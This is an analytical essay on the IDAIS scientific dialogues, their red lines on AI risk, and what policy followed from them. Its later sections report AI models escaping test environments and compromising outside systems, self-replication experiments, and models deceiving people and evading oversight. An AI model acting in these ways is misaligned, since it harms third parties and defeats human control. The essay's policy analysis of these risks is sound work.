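The Financial Times reported the Oxford statement on the eve of the British summit. Its report emphasized that Chinese academics who would attend the summit, including Yao, had signed a warning about existential risk. The newspaper said the statement called for an international regulatory body, but the signatories had asked only for an international coordination process.

The Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* quoted four of the Beijing statement's five red lines, including the one on cyberattacks, but left out the one on deception. Silicon UK covered all five and quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended and found "remarkable agreement" on the lines.

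Tobin wrote the fullest report on Venice, for the New York Times, and also interviewed people outside the dialogues. *AI could soon be beyond our control* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), in Fortune, summarised the proposals but described safety assurance as a pledge by developers, whereas the signatories had wanted states to demand proof.

None of these reports on Beijing and Venice names or quotes Song, but this is weak evidence about her role because the reporters mostly chose Turing Award winners, conveners and former politicians. Tobin does mention Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, who attended and signed at Venice. Confusion between the two Dawns could explain a mistaken Venice tag for Song on FAR.AI's page, though there is no direct evidence that anyone confused them.

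### Officials and policy

The strongest claims of official support come from people involved in the dialogues. FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, without naming the officials or any proposal they liked. After Venice, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quoted Ya-Qin Zhang as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policy, but the quotation does not identify any policy.

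Chinese officials attended the Beijing meeting, which the Financial Times took as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". Their attendance shows that the scientists had access to the government, but officials can attend a meeting without adopting its proposals.

There is firmer evidence that the red lines reached ministers elsewhere. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, spoke in the ministers' session of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, two months after the Beijing meeting. In the remarks Concordia AI published, Tse cited the consensus on five red lines and named deception and autonomous replication as examples. Tse also proposed creating an international network to test for early warning signs and agreeing on how to respond if a system crossed a threshold.

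At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union committed to identifying risk thresholds that frontier systems must not cross without effective mitigation, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*. This commitment should not be credited to Tse's speech or the Beijing statement, because officials usually negotiate such texts before a summit opens, and some AI companies had published similar policies in 2023. It is weaker than the Beijing lines because a developer may cross a threshold if its safeguards are good enough.

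#### Chinese policy

Chinese officials had raised some of the same concerns before the first statement came out. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, a US non-profit that studies AI risk, collects examples. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Oxford signatories asked for a shutdown capacity three months later. On 20 October 2023, the last day of the Oxford meeting and 11 days before the statement appeared, China's foreign ministry released its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported an international institution to govern AI.

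Later Chinese statements resemble the scientists' proposals more closely. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI "always under human control". This is close to the Venice plan for emergency preparedness. But none of the official statements that MIRI quotes mentions IDAIS, and governments can arrive at such general ideas without it.

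In July 2025, the World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan that included shared safety testing, emergency response and the exchange of information about threats. Concordia AI noted that the plan was issued in the conference's name and did not identify a government body to carry it out.

At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a risk framework written with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines and early-warning indicators for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. The laboratory also tested 18 models against them. Of the Chinese documents discussed here, this one comes closest to the Beijing list combined with the Venice thresholds. Some of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement, and the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai meeting, so it is plausible that the dialogues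 influenced the framework. The framework is a guideline for developers, not a law.

Some of the people behind the dialogues also gained a more official platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines this coalition of research bodies, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Three of its leading figures, Fu Ying, Yao and Xue Lan, have signed IDAIS statements.

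Singer and colleagues trace the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who worried about AI in the late 2010s. They think Chinese participation in the Bletchley summit and in the 2023 extinction statement, which Song also signed, helped make AI safety a legitimate subject for policy. The same scientists could have brought their concerns to both IDAIS and the association without one leading to the other.

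The association's launch did not bring binding rules. As of June 2025, its main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions.

Researchers have also used the dialogues as evidence of common ground between the two countries. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the Oxford and Beijing texts among joint statements by American and Chinese representatives. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) cites track II talks as a sign that the two governments could reach an initial consensus on which dangers to test for and where to put red lines. The talks are weak evidence for this, because the participants spoke only for themselves and organisers are likely to invite scientists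 who already take the risks seriously. The same study found that Chinese evaluations focused more on politically sensitive content than on abilities relevant to national security, so the governments could agree to test models and still disagree about what to test for.

### The Global Call and the return of government talks

The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, which Song signed, is the clearest example of later campaigners using the Beijing statement. Its website lists the statement as a precedent and describes a ban on autonomous self-replication as a consensus of senior Chinese and American scientists. The campaign's other precedents include company safety policies and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. The Beijing statement made the campaign's case easier to argue, but the campaign could have existed without it.

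The campaign wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, but even if governments had followed its suggested steps, they could have ended the year only starting to negotiate a treaty. It suggested that states could endorse some initial red lines at India's AI summit in February, then draw up a list at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July. By the end of the year, a UN resolution could invite negotiations, or a group of willing states could launch them.

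In an update written before the July meeting, the organisers reported six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20. The same six kinds of risk had come up at every workshop, including offensive cyber capabilities and loss of control. The organisers took this as a sign of convergence, but because they had convened the workshops themselves, the overlap is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups. They did not report an agreement between governments.

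Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres used the July meeting in Geneva to call for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI. His appeal supports the general aim, but he cannot bind states.

The American and Chinese governments held separate talks on AI. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to them in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The talks then stopped. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries said they would reopen them, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

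The scientists had called for this kind of cooperation, but it had a more immediate cause. Chatham House places the announcement after the limited release of AI models with advanced hacking abilities, especially Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had raised cybersecurity fears worldwide. No source discussed here attributes the decision to IDAIS or the Global Call.

### Objections and replies

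**Rivalry between states.** Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who did not take part in the dialogues, told Tobin that the United States and China were "hugely suspicious of each other's intentions". Each feared that if it slowed down for safety, the other would race ahead. Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) similarly described the two countries as unlikely to slow down for the Global Call's red lines, and compared the many expert appeals to "screaming into the void".

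Bengio answered that American and Soviet scientists had talked during the Cold War and helped bring about coordination on nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can cooperate, but not that they will do so on AI. Inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can determine what a model can do.

A better answer is that a published statement may reduce the suspicion itself. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argued that such a statement could show each side that the other's experts were worried too. That might help avoid a situation in which each country neglects safety because it expects the other to. The argument works only if governments believe the scientists have some influence at home.

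Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed the Venice statement, pointed to the lack of enforcement when she asked Tobin "who are you going to call?" if models began to improve themselves. The Venice proposals were an attempt at an answer, but no government has to follow them.

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines propose enforcement through a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body that verifies compliance. Their best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which shows that states will sometimes accept intrusive checks. Its verification body has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. AI would be a harder case because a model can be copied and its dangerous abilities may be the same ones that make it useful.

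Words such as "unduly" and "substantially" make the thresholds vague and leave regulators much to decide. To address this, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* proposes starting with two boundaries, one for clearly acceptable behaviour and one for clearly unacceptable behaviour. Experts would then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

The Global Call's website has since become more precise about cyberattacks, with examples that are easier to test than "serious financial losses". These now include an AI system carrying out every stage of an attack on well-defended critical infrastructure by itself, and systems finding and exploiting new flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

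Guest and colleagues also listed ways that dialogues like these could backfire. Fynn Heide, one of the report's authors, later co-founded SAIF, so a future organiser helped draw up the list. The report came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the Oxford statement.

Their first worry was that talk of powerful AI might make participants more eager to build it. They suggested that organisers keep the discussion on safety and away from military uses, including cyberattacks, which encourage people to think about national advantage. The Beijing statement nevertheless included a line on cyberattacks, and the London meeting made them a main subject. The London signatories partly avoided this problem by concentrating on criminals and other non-state actors, whom both governments have reason to fear.

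The authors also warned that participants might lose influence at home if others saw them as helping an adversary or conducting unauthorised foreign policy, as had happened to some scientists in the Pugwash conferences. They recommended inviting people from other countries as well, and making clear that everyone spoke for themselves. The IDAIS meetings did include people from elsewhere, such as Singapore and Canada.

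The last risk was that researchers might give away technical knowledge that helped others build more capable systems. Guest and colleagues thought the added danger was small, because researchers can already share such knowledge in papers and at conferences. Their remedies included rules against sharing technical details.

They recommended that organisers consider keeping attendance private or announcing only some of the names. If IDAIS did this, the lack of a public record of Song at the meetings would be even weaker evidence that she did not attend.

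### The cyberattack line and the incidents of 2026

Under the Beijing line, no AI system should be able to "autonomously execute" cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes how several AI models got out of poorly secured test environments that year and compromised outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reviewed four incidents involving its own models. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

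| Condition in the line | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Models broke into outside systems that no tester had meant them to attack | Yes, on the most natural reading |
| A cyberattack | Models compromised real systems belonging to others | Yes |
| Serious financial losses or equivalent harm | Reuters reports no such losses or harm | Not shown |

Whether the incidents meet the first condition is open to some dispute, because people had given the models their tasks as part of cybersecurity tests. The incidents may not qualify if "autonomously" means that a system must decide for itself to attack someone. But the word describes how a system carries out an attack, which it can do autonomously without having chosen the goal. The narrower reading would also exempt a model that carried out an entire bank robbery on a criminal's instructions.

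The red line concerns what a system can do, and a model that mistakes its target for a simulation is no less able to break in. The mistake matters for judging the model's intentions, but Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

The third condition is the hardest to assess. Since the red line bans an ability, a system can cross it without anyone losing money. The incidents show that models could get into real systems, but causing serious losses might take further steps and would depend on what those systems controlled.

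Some models of late 2026 can probably do what the red line forbids, though the test incidents do not prove it. According to Chatham House, Anthropic says that Mythos can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user directs it to. A successful intrusion can also do far more damage than the attacker expects. In 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and hit more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide, partly by accident.

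These cases do expose a weakness in the plan for enforcing the red line, which relied on testing in closed environments. The environments were not closed, and the tests themselves put outsiders at risk. A regulator that required more testing for hacking abilities would also have to set standards for containment.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks, Reuters reported. He may be right about the cause, and the misconfiguration Anthropic found supports this view. But the Beijing line applies even without an existential risk. Even if better engineering kept a capable model contained, the model would still have the ability the signatories wanted to rule out.

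Governments and companies have not banned that ability. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, with no formal means of enforcement. Even the scientists, in their open letter of October, asked for containment rather than a ban. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

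### The other four lines

The strongest evidence on self-replication comes from laboratory experiments. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) and *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) both report that AI systems copied themselves, and the second cites the Beijing statement. The experimenters had allowed the copying, but success without human help is still evidence of the banned ability. Surviving and spreading on the open internet would be much harder.

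On weapons, the Global Call for AI Red Lines notes that leading companies rated the biological risk from their 2025 models as medium to high, but those ratings do not establish whether the models "substantially" help someone to design a weapon. AI companies have also reported models deceiving people and evading oversight, but the Beijing text says "consistently", and occasional deception does not meet that standard. Power seeking remains the hardest line to judge. A model that breaks into an outside system to finish a task has gained access it should not have, but whether that crosses the line depends on how "unduly" is read.
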